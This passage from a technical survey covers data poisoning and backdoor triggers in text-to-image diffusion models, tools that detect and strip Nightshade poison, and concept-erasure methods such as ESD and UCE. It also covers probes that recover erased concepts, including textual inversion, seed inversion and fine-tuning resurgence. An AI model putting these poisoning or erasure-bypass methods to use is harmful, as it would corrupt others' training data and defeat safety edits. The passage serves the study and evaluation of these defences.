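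Versions 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5 also all continue from 1.2 rather than from one another. Version 1.5 had by far the most additional training, yet it did slightly worse than 1.4. The team explain this by citing evidence that 1.5 is a little less capable. However, they cite *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, a benchmark for models that produce text, so they probably meant a related benchmark for image generators.

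The jump between versions 1.2 and 1.3 may also be due to training for classifier-free guidance, which CompVis began only with version 1.3. This training may have helped the model follow SilentBadDiffusion's long lists of phrases. The versions may therefore differ as much in how well they respond to guidance as in their general ability to combine elements. A test with guidance switched off could help separate the two effects.

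All five versions have the same architecture, number of parameters and text encoder. The comparison is therefore evidence about further training of one network, but it doesn't show that a larger or newer model would be easier to poison.

Lapid and Dubin (2025), in *Losing Control*, compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 with version 2 and found no consistent order between them. They poisoned the training of ControlNet, an add-on that guides a generator with an extra image such as an outline drawing. The trigger was a small logo in that extra image, and the target was an unwanted picture chosen by the attacker. They used 1,000 training images from each of two datasets, so poisoning 1% of a dataset's images means poisoning about ten.

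| Dataset | Poisoned share | Success, version 1.5 | Success, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1% | 91% | 90% |
| ImageNet | 5% | 100% | 98% |
| ImageNet | 10% | 89% | 100% |
| CelebA-HQ (faces) | 1% | 64% | 98% |
| CelebA-HQ (faces) | 5% | 96% | 74% |
| CelebA-HQ (faces) | 10% | 96% | 92% |

On faces, version 2 was much easier to attack than version 1.5 at 1% poisoning and much harder at 5%. The attack's success rate on version 2 even fell from 98% to 74% when Lapid and Dubin added more poison, which suggests that results vary a lot between training runs. These results show that the SilentBadDiffusion claim can't cover poisoning in general, though they don't test it directly because the attack doesn't require the model to combine several elements. Hydra also succeeded slightly less often on Stable Diffusion 3.5 than on 1.5, which gives no sign that newer models are easier targets.

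### Removing the poison

No independent team seems to have repeated Nightshade's main experiment on either the original models or the transformer models of 2025 and 2026. Outside researchers have mostly worked on removing the poison before training. *LightShed*, presented in 2025, reports that its detector recognised 99.98% of Nightshade images and raised no false alarms on clean ones. According to the University of Cambridge, whose researchers helped develop it, LightShed learns what the poison looks like from publicly available poisoned examples and then removes it.

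At that detection rate, 2 in 10,000 poisoned images would get through, so an attacker who needed 100 of them in the training data would have to publish about 500,000. But the rate applies to the kinds of poisoned images LightShed has learned to recognise, and a new version of Nightshade could leave different marks. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports this kind of weakness with Mist, another protection tool. People preferred clean images to LightShed's output more than 85% of the time. They also preferred GPT-4o's redrawn images to LightShed's, so a company may not need a specialised cleaning tool. However, these ratings measure how the images look and don't show what a generator would learn from them.

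AI-written captions may also change how the attack works. Many newer generators are trained on captions that another AI model writes for each picture. If Nightshade's changes caused the captioning model to label a picture of a dog "cat", the picture would no longer give the generator false information about dogs. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025), from the same university as Nightshade, exploits this weakness by altering images so that the captioning model describes them wrongly. The company's own software then creates mislabelled pairs, as in the simple version of Nightshade, and the attacker needs no access to the captions.

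### The missing test at full scale

None of these studies poisons the pretraining of a text-to-image model at full scale. Shan and colleagues trained a model from scratch, but on only a million pairs. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) came much closer in scale, but with an OpenCLIP model, which matches pictures with text and doesn't generate images. They found that some image links in LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B, pointed to web domains that anyone could buy for a total of $1,000. They replaced images from those links in their own copy of the dataset, left the captions unchanged and trained the model on it. Poisoning 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the data, changed the model's classification of a chosen picture in 60% of cases.

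This is far below the shares at which SilentBadDiffusion stopped working, but the task was easier. Carlini and colleagues attached a wrong label to one particular picture, and the dataset contained few if any clean examples to contradict it. Nightshade has to change what a model draws for "dog" even though the model also trains on thousands of clean images of dogs. Carlini and colleagues also chose only ten target classes, so the 60% figure may rest on very few trials.

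Differences in the number of passes through the data make the results even harder to extend to image generators. Carlini and colleagues trained for 32 epochs, and SilentBadDiffusion needed 36 to 51 on average to produce its first copy in version 1.4, even with 10% poison. If each step used 2,048 pairs, CompVis' final 225,000 steps for that version covered about 461 million pairs, less than one pass through a subset of 600 million. That stage would therefore have included many of the poisoned pictures once or not at all.

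## Erasing a concept by changing the weights

In 2023, two methods made it possible to erase a concept from Stable Diffusion 1 without retraining the model from scratch. ESD fine-tunes the denoiser against a frozen copy of itself, and UCE calculates new cross-attention matrices without any training. Both need only the concept's name, such as "Van Gogh" or "nudity".

### ESD trains the denoiser to steer away

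Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced ESD, short for Erased Stable Diffusion. Guidance adds a multiple of ε(c) − ε(∅), the shift that a prompt causes. ESD subtracts a multiple of it and trains the model to give the result as its ordinary prediction for the erased prompt. If ε* is the frozen original, c the name of the concept and η the strength of the erasure, the training target is:

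target = ε*(zₜ, ∅) − η · [ε*(zₜ, c) − ε*(zₜ, ∅)]

Suppose the original model predicts 0.2 for one number in the latent without a prompt and 0.5 with the prompt "Van Gogh". The shift is 0.3, so the target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 with η = 1 and 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7 with η = 3.

In each training step, the copy being trained to forget Van Gogh partly denoises a latent with his name as the prompt. The frozen model then predicts the noise in that latent twice, with and without the name, and the formula combines the two predictions. Training moves the copy's own prediction for "Van Gogh" towards the result. The team trained for 1,000 steps per concept, using one latent per step.

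The formula comes from the goal that the new model should produce an image x with a probability proportional to P(x) / P(c|x)^η, where both terms come from the original model. If two images were equally likely under the original model, and one has a 0.8 probability of counting as a Van Gogh and the other 0.1, the second becomes eight times as likely as the first with η = 1 and 512 times as likely with η = 3. A denoiser's predictions correspond to gradients of log probabilities, so the division becomes a subtraction of predictions.

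Guidance amplifies this effect when the edited model generates images. If the model predicts −0.1 for "Van Gogh" and still predicts 0.2 without a prompt, a guidance weight of 7.5 gives 0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.3) = −2.05, compared with 2.45 for the original model. The name still strongly affects the prediction, but in the opposite direction. *All but One* (2023) reports that ESD tends to replace an erased concept with unrelated content, and this reversal may be the reason.

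The outcome also depends on which weights the training can change. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u changes the other layers of the U-Net. Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar pictures of a car, only one of which came from a prompt containing the word "car". Cross-attention contributed to the car only in that picture, but self-attention, which relates parts of the image to one another, contributed in both. ESD-x is therefore suited to erasing a style that users name in the prompt. When the team erased Van Gogh's style with ESD-u, other painters' styles changed too. That wider effect is useful for erasing nudity, which often appears even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

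### What ESD removed in 2023

The team tested ESD on Stable Diffusion 1.4. For artistic styles, they compared ESD-x with two inference-time methods, which act only while the model generates a picture. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) adds a term to the guidance formula that steers away from a listed concept. A negative prompt does something similar by replacing the empty prompt with the artist's name.

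In a study covering five modern artists and series, thirteen people looked at five real works by an artist and rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that another picture was by the same artist.

| Source of the picture | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The artist | 3.85 |
| A similar human artist | 3.16 |
| Unedited model | 3.21 |
| Negative prompt | 2.22 |
| SLD | 2.00 |
| ESD-x | 1.12 |

ESD-x removed the resemblance most thoroughly. Its resemblance rating was also far below that of a similar human artist, so its pictures moved much further from the style than they needed to just to avoid imitating one person. When the prompt named an artist whom the team had not erased, ESD-x pictures averaged 2.92, compared with 2.50 for SLD, 2.44 for the negative prompt and 3.21 for the unedited model. This suggests that all three methods did some damage to other styles.

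To test the erasure of nudity, the team generated 4,703 images from the I2P prompts and checked them with the NudeNet detector. The original model produced 796 images with exposed body parts, and ESD-u reduced this to 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which Stability AI had trained on filtered images, still produced 417, and its new text encoder may account for part of the reduction from the original model.

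Stronger edits removed slightly more nudity but did much more damage to pictures of ordinary objects. The last column shows the drop in a classifier's accuracy at recognising these objects in the edited models' pictures.

| Strength η | Reduction in nudity | Loss of accuracy on objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Inference-time methods can match these reductions. On a broader classifier score for sexual content in I2P pictures, SLD's strongest setting lowered the average from 0.35 to 0.06, and ESD-u with η = 1 lowered it to 0.16. The argument for changing the weights is that anyone who has the model files can switch SLD off. Gandikota and colleagues also claimed that users could not get around ESD even with access to the weights, but their experiments did not include a determined attempt to recover an erased concept.

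One test of rewording used ESD-x to erase descriptions of the Eiffel Tower, such as "Famous Tower in Paris", and then prompted the model for the tower by name. The tower appeared in 38 of 100 pictures on average, down from 79, so the erasure extended beyond the exact words but was only partial.

### UCE solves for new matrices

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (UCE; Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) calculates the new weights instead of training the model. Like EvilEdit, UCE edits the key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers. It gives each concept to be erased a replacement, such as "art" for a painter's name or the empty prompt for "nudity". The user can also list concepts that should stay unchanged.

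Let W_old be one of the original matrices, E the set of erased concepts with text vectors cᵢ, and P the set of preserved ones with vectors cⱼ. The desired output vᵢ for an erased concept is what the old matrix gives for its replacement. UCE looks for the matrix W that minimises:

Σ_E ‖W cᵢ − vᵢ‖² + Σ_P ‖W cⱼ − W_old cⱼ‖²

This is an ordinary least-squares problem. Setting its derivative to zero gives the answer in one step:

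W = (Σ_E vᵢ cᵢᵀ + Σ_P W_old cⱼ cⱼᵀ) · (Σ_E cᵢ cᵢᵀ + Σ_P cⱼ cⱼᵀ)⁻¹

For example, suppose text vectors have two numbers instead of 768, and the old matrix copies its input. "Van Gogh" is (1, 0) and "art" is (0, 1). The edit should map "Van Gogh" to "art" and leave "art" unchanged. The second bracket is then the identity matrix, so W equals the first bracket, which has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). This W sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (0, 1), as intended.

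Cézanne's vector, (0.6, 0.8), overlaps with Van Gogh's, so the edit changes his output from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4) even though it doesn't mention him. Van Gogh's output moves by (−1, 1), and Cézanne's moves by 0.6 times as much because his vector has a component of 0.6 in Van Gogh's direction. The last column below shows the result of adding Cézanne to the preserved list.

| Concept | Output before | After, Cézanne not listed | After, Cézanne preserved |
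|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.18, 0.82) |
| Art | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.24, 0.76) |
| Cézanne | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (0.3, 1.1) |

"Cézanne" now moves only half as far, but some of "Van Gogh" returns and "art" also shifts, because the matrix can fully satisfy only two of the three requirements.

With real text vectors, erasure and preservation conflict less, but they still conflict. The second bracket is invertible only if the listed vectors span all 768 dimensions. Gandikota and colleagues therefore add a preservation term along every coordinate, which pulls the whole matrix towards its old values, like the second term in EvilEdit's formula. This limits the damage to unlisted concepts but also weakens the erasure.

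In *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that UCE causes this interference by adding a correction to the matrix, which changes the lengths of its columns and the angles between them. In a small experiment with the word "cat", halving all the weights hardly changed the picture, rotating all the columns together changed the animal, and rotating each column separately ruined the image. They therefore erase concepts by rotating the whole matrix, and report erasing 100 concepts in 4.3 seconds.

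A rotation preserves the angle between any two outputs, so it can't move the output for "Van Gogh" onto the output for "art" and also leave "art" exactly where it was. In its basic form, this method also requires a compromise between erasure and preservation.

### What UCE removed, and how many concepts it could take

Both teams erased objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4 one at a time, using ten easily recognised ImageNet classes. They generated 500 pictures per class and used a ResNet-50 image classifier to identify the object in each. The UCE team did not specify any concepts to preserve in this test. The table shows how often the classifier recognised the erased class and, in the last two columns, the other nine.

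| Erased class | Unedited | ESD-u | UCE | Other classes, ESD-u | Other classes, UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 73.8% | 54.2% | 8.4% | 71.6% | 80.2% |
| Parachute | 98.0% | 23.8% | 1.4% | 65.4% | 77.4% |
| Garbage truck | 85.4% | 10.4% | 14.8% | 51.5% | 78.7% |
| French horn | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 49.4% | 77.0% |
| Average of all ten | 78.2% | 12.6% | 2.6% | 63.2% | 79.8% |

UCE did better on average in both respects. ESD-u often removed only the typical details of a church, such as crosses and tinted windows, and left the building. The average includes cassette players, which the classifier recognised in only 15.6% of the unedited model's pictures, so their disappearance is weak evidence of how well either method works.

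Gandikota and colleagues report that UCE reduced nudity by 49%, compared with 64% for ESD-u. The earlier ESD paper reported 83% for ESD-u with the same prompts, detector and base model. The two papers share a first author, yet their results for ESD-u differ by 19 percentage points on what looks like the same test, so small gaps between methods in other papers deserve little weight.

UCE's main attraction was its ability to make many edits at once in less than a minute. The UCE team erased some of a set of 1,000 artists and listed the rest to be preserved. They then generated pictures from MS-COCO captions with the original and edited models, using the same prompt and starting noise for each pair, and used LPIPS to measure how different the two pictures looked.

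| Artists erased | CLIP score | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.32 | 14.49 | – |
| 10 | 31.48 | 15.56 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 30.08 | 15.09 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 16.79 | 85.48 | 0.47 |

With up to 100 artists erased, the pictures still matched their captions, although LPIPS scores showed that the pictures had changed. Erasing 500 badly damaged the model. The experiment can't separate the effect of erasing more artists from the effect of preserving fewer, because each additional erased artist meant one fewer on the preserved list. When the team erased only ten artists, they found that preserving at least 500 others was important for protecting the styles of artists on neither list.

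### Other ways to edit the weights

Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text to Image Diffusion Models*, fine-tune the model so that its pictures for the target concept, such as Grumpy Cat, match those for a broader one, such as cats. This gives the model a definite replacement, which ESD lacks. MACE trains a separate LoRA adapter for each concept and merges the adapters with a formula similar to UCE's. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), MACE can erase up to 100 concepts at once, but training all the adapters takes a lot of computation.

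Researchers still adapt both 2023 methods. *Empty SPACE* (2026) modifies UCE's calculation to produce a sparse matrix, one with many zeros. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version of ESD's loss that uses the velocities of flow-matching models instead of predicted noise.

### Damage to similar, related and unrelated concepts

The original papers measured damage mainly with everyday captions or with objects that have little in common, such as golf balls and French horns. The example with Cézanne suggests that the worst damage should be closer to the erased concept. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended*, built a benchmark called EraseBench to look there. Its more than 100 concepts include four kinds of neighbour:

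- objects that look alike, such as a cat and a tiger;
- artists with similar styles, such as Van Gogh and Cézanne;
- members of the same wider category, such as a goldfish and a guppy;
- things that people often mention together, such as the sun and the moon.

For each target, the benchmark has prompts for the concept itself, synonyms or paraphrases, and neighbouring concepts. Amara and colleagues erased the targets from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with five methods, wrote more than ten prompts per concept and generated ten images for each prompt. They used a CLIP model to check whether the requested concept appeared.

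Besides ESD, UCE and MACE, the tests also covered two methods that train against prompts designed to bring the concept back. Receler adds small layers after the cross-attention layers to remove the concept from the cross-attention output. AdvUnlearn combines ESD's training objective with a search for such prompts and a set of ordinary prompts that should keep working.

In the next table, lower is better in the two columns about the erased object, and higher is better in the other three. The first three columns come from the test of similar-looking objects.

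| Method | Erased object | Its synonyms | Similar objects | Similar artists | Paired concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 86.5% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 50.5% | 65.9% | 40.3% | 70.6% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 68.3% | 82.7% | 61.0% | 86.1% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 37.7% | 66.4% | 49.2% | 70.7% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 20.0% | 65.4% | 22.8% | 57.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 39.1% | 64.3% | 27.4% | 64.6% |

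Receler erased objects most thoroughly, but after it erased one painter's style, CLIP recognised the styles of similar painters in the model's images only a third as often as before. UCE preserved related concepts best but erased objects least thoroughly. All five methods were less effective on synonyms than on the erased name itself, so a model that no longer draws a cat when prompted with "cat" may still draw one when prompted with "tabby".

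Amara and colleagues report little or no effect on unrelated concepts, however, such as hot air balloons after erasing cats. This doesn't fit well with the earlier object test, in which ESD-u lowered recognition of mostly unrelated classes by 15 points. ESD-u may be an exception because it changes layers that the model uses for every prompt. In describing ESD, the team doesn't specify which variant it ran.

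CLIP could miss damage that people would notice, so the team also used Gemini 1.5 and human raters. Gemini answered questions about the content of 6,246 pictures. For concepts that had not been erased, the share of correct answers fell from 77.6% with the original model to 74.3% with UCE, 68.6% with AdvUnlearn and 67.9% with MACE. Eleven people compared pairs of pictures from the original model and from models edited with UCE or AdvUnlearn. They tended to prefer the original model's pictures for quality and lack of distortion, even though UCE had looked almost harmless in the CLIP test.

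One remedy is to preserve the neighbours explicitly. When Amara and colleagues erased cats while preserving tigers and panthers, pictures of the neighbours improved. But as they added more animals to preserve, cats gradually came back, much as part of Van Gogh did in the example with two-number vectors. Erasing a word together with its synonyms worked better than erasing the word alone, and it distorted related pictures less.

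The ranking of methods is less certain than the conflict between erasing a concept and protecting its neighbours. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) compared ESD and UCE on objects and got nearly the opposite result from EraseBench. In its tests, UCE erased the target objects best and preserved other objects worst, while ESD erased least. UCE's own paper reported that UCE was better than ESD-u at both erasing and preserving. The choice of replacement concept may explain some of the disagreement. EraseBench used the empty prompt for every method that needs a replacement, and UCE computes a different matrix when the replacement changes.

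Fuchi and Takagi (2025) argue in *Erasing with Precision* that after Elon Musk has been erased from a model, a prompt for his photograph should ideally still produce a photograph of a person, a requirement that a simple detection rate doesn't measure. In their benchmark, EraseEval, GPT-4o describes the pictures generated before and after erasure. The benchmark compares the descriptions and gives a score of zero if the target still appears. Other parts of it test indirect prompts and unrelated concepts.

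EraseEval multiplies its four scores and takes the fourth root, so one low score sharply reduces the result. Three scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1 give 0.52, compared with an ordinary average of 0.70. In tests of 11 methods on 18 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4, most methods preserved unrelated concepts, but when a prompt named the target, many produced images that didn't follow the rest of the prompt. Many also failed on indirect prompts. For example, after one method had erased Van Gogh's style, a request for a painting of a "starry night" brought it back. The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark also scores erasure methods on several criteria, not just whether the target disappears.

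### Erasing a concept and removing training images

If a painter asks a company to remove her work from its model, concept erasure can stop the model from imitating her when a prompt contains her name. Removing the influence of her pictures is a different task, which requires producing the model the company would have had if it had never trained on them. Gandikota and colleagues also make this distinction. Methods for removing training data start from a known set of images, while ESD targets a concept the model may have learned from a large and unknown part of its data.

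A model can still be influenced by a concept's images after the concept has been successfully erased, and the formula for ESD helps to show why. In the example above, the edited model learns to predict −0.1 for "Van Gogh". In a model trained without his name or paintings, the name would probably have little effect, and the prediction would be close to the 0.2 given without a prompt. The edited model is steered away from his style, which is possible only because the frozen copy supplied a direction learned from his paintings.

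UCE preserves even more of what the model originally learned, since it changes only the matrices that feed the prompt into the denoiser. If the training data contained 1,000 of the painter's works and only 300 captions named her, the other 700 works would still have shaped how the model draws light or faces, and an edit targeting her name would do little to change that.

Removing images of a concept from the training data may not stop a model from producing it. Stability AI removed sexual images before it trained Stable Diffusion 2.0, and the model still produced hundreds of pictures with exposed body parts. Similarly, a model could learn a painter's style from her imitators even if a company deleted every picture she made from the training data.

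ESD comes closest to removing a particular image in a test with Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The team added noise to the real painting and trained on that instead of on generated pictures. The model stopped reproducing the painting, while its version of Van Gogh's style and other memorised artworks hardly changed. When the team erased several artworks at once, other memorised artworks changed as well. This kind of erasure is useful for a complaint about copying, but the experiment doesn't test whether the painting still affects how the model draws other night skies.

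A direct test would compare the edited model with a retrained one, as Fuchi and Takagi proposed in 2024, on many prompts that don't mention the painter. Using a smaller model, such as the one Shan and colleagues trained from scratch for Nightshade, would make retraining feasible.

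## Testing whether an erased concept is gone

An edited model that no longer draws a church for the prompt "church" may have lost the ability to draw churches, or it may still have that ability and just respond differently to the word. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) tried to tell these cases apart by erasing concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods and then attempting to recover them in several ways.

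The images an edited model generates for an erased concept's name can't show whether the concept is gone. A diffusion model generates a coherent picture even from a random string of letters, so if the prompt "church" produces a landscape, the model may have lost the concept or may only have stopped connecting the name to it.

### Avoidance and removal

In what Lu and colleagues call guidance-based avoidance, the edit changes what a prompt steers the model towards, but the model's weights retain the ability to generate the concept. In destruction-based removal, the edit makes the model unlikely to generate the concept whatever the input. The word "church" might still steer the model towards churches, but it would produce something similar that it can still generate.

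If erasure only makes the model avoid a concept, the right input should still produce it, and images of other concepts should get only slightly worse. If erasure removes the concept, such inputs should fail, images of related concepts should degrade more, and the model should tend to draw the same substitute each time.

The seven methods include UCE and both versions of ESD. Gradient ascent changes the weights to increase the denoiser's error on pictures of the concept, the reverse of ordinary training. The task-vector method fine-tunes a copy of the model to draw the concept more readily, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. Lu and colleagues used a strength of 1.75, so if fine-tuning changes a weight from 0.50 to 0.52, the method sets the original weight to 0.50 − 1.75 × 0.02 = 0.465. RECE repeats an edit like UCE's, each time also erasing text vectors that still produce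 the concept. STEREO searches for prompts that bring the concept back and fine-tunes the model to resist them.

The team erased ten objects (including churches, golf balls and garbage trucks) and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. They used a ResNet-50 classifier to check each picture for the erased object. According to the paper's appendix, the detection rates exclude the three styles.

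### Four kinds of probe

Lu and colleagues searched for inputs that could still produce the erased concept. They used textual inversion to train a new word's vector on pictures of that concept, and an attack called UnlearnDiffAtk to search for an altered prompt.

Other probes give the model visual context. For inpainting, the team covered the middle of a picture of the concept and had the edited model fill the gap. For completion, they ran the unedited model for the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model for the rest, an approach they credit to *Unlearning or Concealment?* (Sharma, Sarkar and colleagues, 2024). The noise probe uses an ordinary prompt and adds random noise after every denoising step, so that the picture can deviate from its normal path.

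The table shows how often the classifier found the erased object. The last column shows how often it recognised concepts the team had not erased, so higher is better there.

| Method | Prompt with the name | Textual inversion | UnlearnDiffAtk | Completion after 10 steps | Added noise | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
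| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

All seven methods look successful when the prompt names the object. With textual inversion, their results range from 0.6% for gradient ascent to 71.2% for UCE. UCE's result fits its design, since it edits the cross-attention matrices and a newly trained vector can get around that edit.

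The methods that resist textual inversion best also do the most damage to other concepts. Even so, gradient ascent affects the erased objects in particular, as must be the case if the removal hypothesis is correct. The classifier recognised other concepts about 70% as often with gradient ascent as with UCE. If gradient ascent resisted textual inversion only by making the model worse at drawing in general, textual inversion should still have brought the erased object back about 50% of the time, but it did so only 0.6% of the time.

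RECE shows how much a ranking can depend on the choice of attack. It ranks close to STEREO when tested only with UnlearnDiffAtk, but close to ESD-x when tested only with textual inversion. ESD may look weaker here than it should, because Lu and colleagues trained it for 200 steps instead of the original 1,000.

The team also tracked what replaced the concept as they strengthened an edit. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the pictures moved steadily away from the concept and often settled on one substitute. With ESD, stronger edits made less and less difference, and the substitutes varied much as pictures generated without a prompt do. This fits the two hypotheses, but a consistent substitute does not prove removal, because UCE can also produce one when its user chooses the replacement.

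### How much of the answer a probe contains

Recovering a concept with a probe shows that the model still stores it only if the probe didn't supply the concept itself. Inpainting meets this condition poorly, because the covered box measured 225 × 225 pixels in a 512 × 512 picture and left about 81% of a real example of the concept visible. The classifier then judged the whole picture, including the part that the edited model hadn't drawn. It found the object in 61.7% to 69.1% of pictures from the edited models and 77.7% of those from the unedited one. These rates are so close that they provide little evidence about erasure.

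CLIP scores for the filled area alone are more useful. They were 29.5 for the unedited model, 26.9 for UCE, 25.9 for the task vector and 22.7 for STEREO. The task-vector model also filled in a recognisable piece of *The Starry Night*, although it had resisted textual inversion. However, a model that retained nothing about Van Gogh could still continue the brushstrokes around the gap.

A partly denoised image already gives the edited model part of the concept, because the early denoising steps largely settle the layout. STEREO's detection rate was 3.2% when the unedited model had done five steps and 21.2% when it had done ten, so some of that increase probably comes from the unedited model's work. But the task-vector model reached only 6.1% from the same kind of start, though it draws other concepts better than STEREO does. The start alone therefore can't explain STEREO's 21.2%, and STEREO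 probably kept some knowledge of the concept that searched-for inputs had failed to reveal. Comparing completion rates across edited models is more informative than treating any single rate as a measure of how much knowledge remains.

Textual inversion uses pictures of the concept during the search, but it gives the model only one vector of 768 numbers, whereas an image latent holds 16,384. Most of the detail in a recovered church must therefore come from the weights. The model could still be assembling the church from towers and arched windows, which it learned from images of other buildings. The classifier would count the result as a church, and it isn't obvious that a good erasure method should prevent that.

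The noise probe supplies no information about the concept, so it should be the cleanest of the four, but its scoring is weak because Lu and colleagues generated 24 pictures per prompt and kept the one with the highest CLIP score for the concept. ESD-x draws the erased object in 3.6% of ordinary pictures. If the pictures were independent, the chance of at least one success in 24 would be 1 − 0.964²⁴, or nearly 60%. The 30.7% in the table is therefore no evidence that the added noise uncovered anything. Two standard samplers that add ordinary amounts of noise already gave about 20% for ESD-x, which points the same way.

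The noise probe may still catch cases that the others miss. In one example, using the same prompt and random seed, it recovered a church from models edited with gradient ascent and STEREO after both input searches had failed.

### Seeds that reproduce erased pictures

In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) looked for a seed that would make an edited model reproduce a given picture of an erased concept. A seed is the random latent from which generation starts, and they searched for it by running the denoising process in reverse from the picture. They tested nine erasure methods and six concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.4, though not every combination. The edited models reproduced the pictures closely in every case tested.

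A close copy proves little by itself. The seed has as many numbers as the latent it must produce, so it can carry the whole picture. Rusanovsky and colleagues therefore add an argument about likelihood. In normal use, each number in a seed comes from a standard normal distribution. If an edit had really removed churches, they reason, only very improbable seeds should produce one. They measure the negative log-likelihood of a seed z with k numbers, where a lower value means a more likely seed:

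NLL(z) = (k/2) · log(2π) + ½ · Σ zᵢ²

With k = 16,384, random seeds score about 23,250 on average, and a lower score means a more likely seed. The seed that reproduced one church image in a model with churches erased scored 23,050, so it was slightly more likely than average. The team conclude that the concept is still within the model's normal range.

The formula depends only on the sum of the squared numbers, which is the square of the vector's length. A seed counts as "likely" if its length is about 128, as it is for almost every random seed. The score doesn't measure how many of those seeds lead to a church, so it can't show that a user would ever get one by chance.

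To compare concepts, Rusanovsky and colleagues measure the distance between the erased concept's seeds and ordinary random seeds, then divide it by the corresponding distance for everyday MS-COCO pictures. A successful erasure should give a high ratio.

| Concept | Unedited model | ESD | AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 2.06 | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| Parachute | 2.17 | 2.43 | 2.15 |
| Tench (a fish) | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.52 |

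The ratios differ far more between concepts than between edited and unedited models. Either the edits barely changed how the denoiser handles these pictures, or inversion can reproduce nearly any picture regardless of what the model has learned.

In one test, the team cut a church picture into small patches, shuffled them and inverted the result. The seed scored 23,890, about seven standard deviations worse than an average random seed, and the copy was much poorer. Inversion evidently doesn't work equally well on every image. But a scrambled image resembles nothing in the training data, so a better control would be an ordinary-looking object that the model wasn't trained on.

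The same study also found that many seeds can produce the same picture. For each of five pictures per concept, the team recovered at least ten seeds, which pointed in clearly different directions. An edit that stopped one seed from producing a picture of a particular church would leave others that still could, so Rusanovsky and colleagues doubt that complete erasure is feasible.

### Concepts that return after ordinary fine-tuning

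In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary fine-tuning can undo an erasure by accident. They erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, fine-tuned the edited models on pictures that didn't show those concepts, and checked whether the concepts had come back. They call such a return "concept resurgence."

The largest test erased 100 celebrities from the model, then fine-tuned it on 250 generated pictures of ten other celebrities. Another test erased cars, ships and birds, then fine-tuned the model on pictures of things such as trout, bees and roses. The tests covered ESD, UCE, MACE and four other methods that fine-tune the model. Two of these four, SalUn and SHS, first select the weights that matter most to the concept. The table shows how often classifiers found the erased people and objects.

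| Method | Celebrities, before | Celebrities, after | Objects, before | Objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| SHS | 7.5% | 89.3% | 39.9% | 99.9% |
| SDD | 55.6% | 96.5% | 0.0% | 35.5% |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% | 83.1% | 91.3% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

The celebrity results are better evidence of stored knowledge than the inpainting or inversion results. None of the fine-tuning images showed an erased person, so the model could not have learned Andrew Garfield's face from those portraits of other people, such as Jimmy Carter. Garfield's face must still have been in the weights, and the erasure had only suppressed it.

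Celebrities erased with MACE resurged after little further training. In a smaller test with ten celebrities, fine-tuning on 50 pictures produced 16% resurgence, and 20 training steps with 250 pictures produced 12%. Suriyakumar and colleagues report modest resurgence for MACE on all four of their tasks, but the evidence is clear only for celebrities. The rate for objects fell, and the changes for the character Iron Man and for unsafe content were within the reported uncertainty.

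The fine-tuning pictures in the celebrity test were only partly "unrelated" to what had been erased. Their captions had forms such as "A portrait of" followed by a celebrity's name, so they trained the model to turn a name into a particular face, which is close to the ability that the erasure had suppressed. Fine-tuning on landscapes might bring back fewer celebrities. This objection applies less to the object test, where fine-tuning still reversed erasure by ESD and EraseDiff almost completely.

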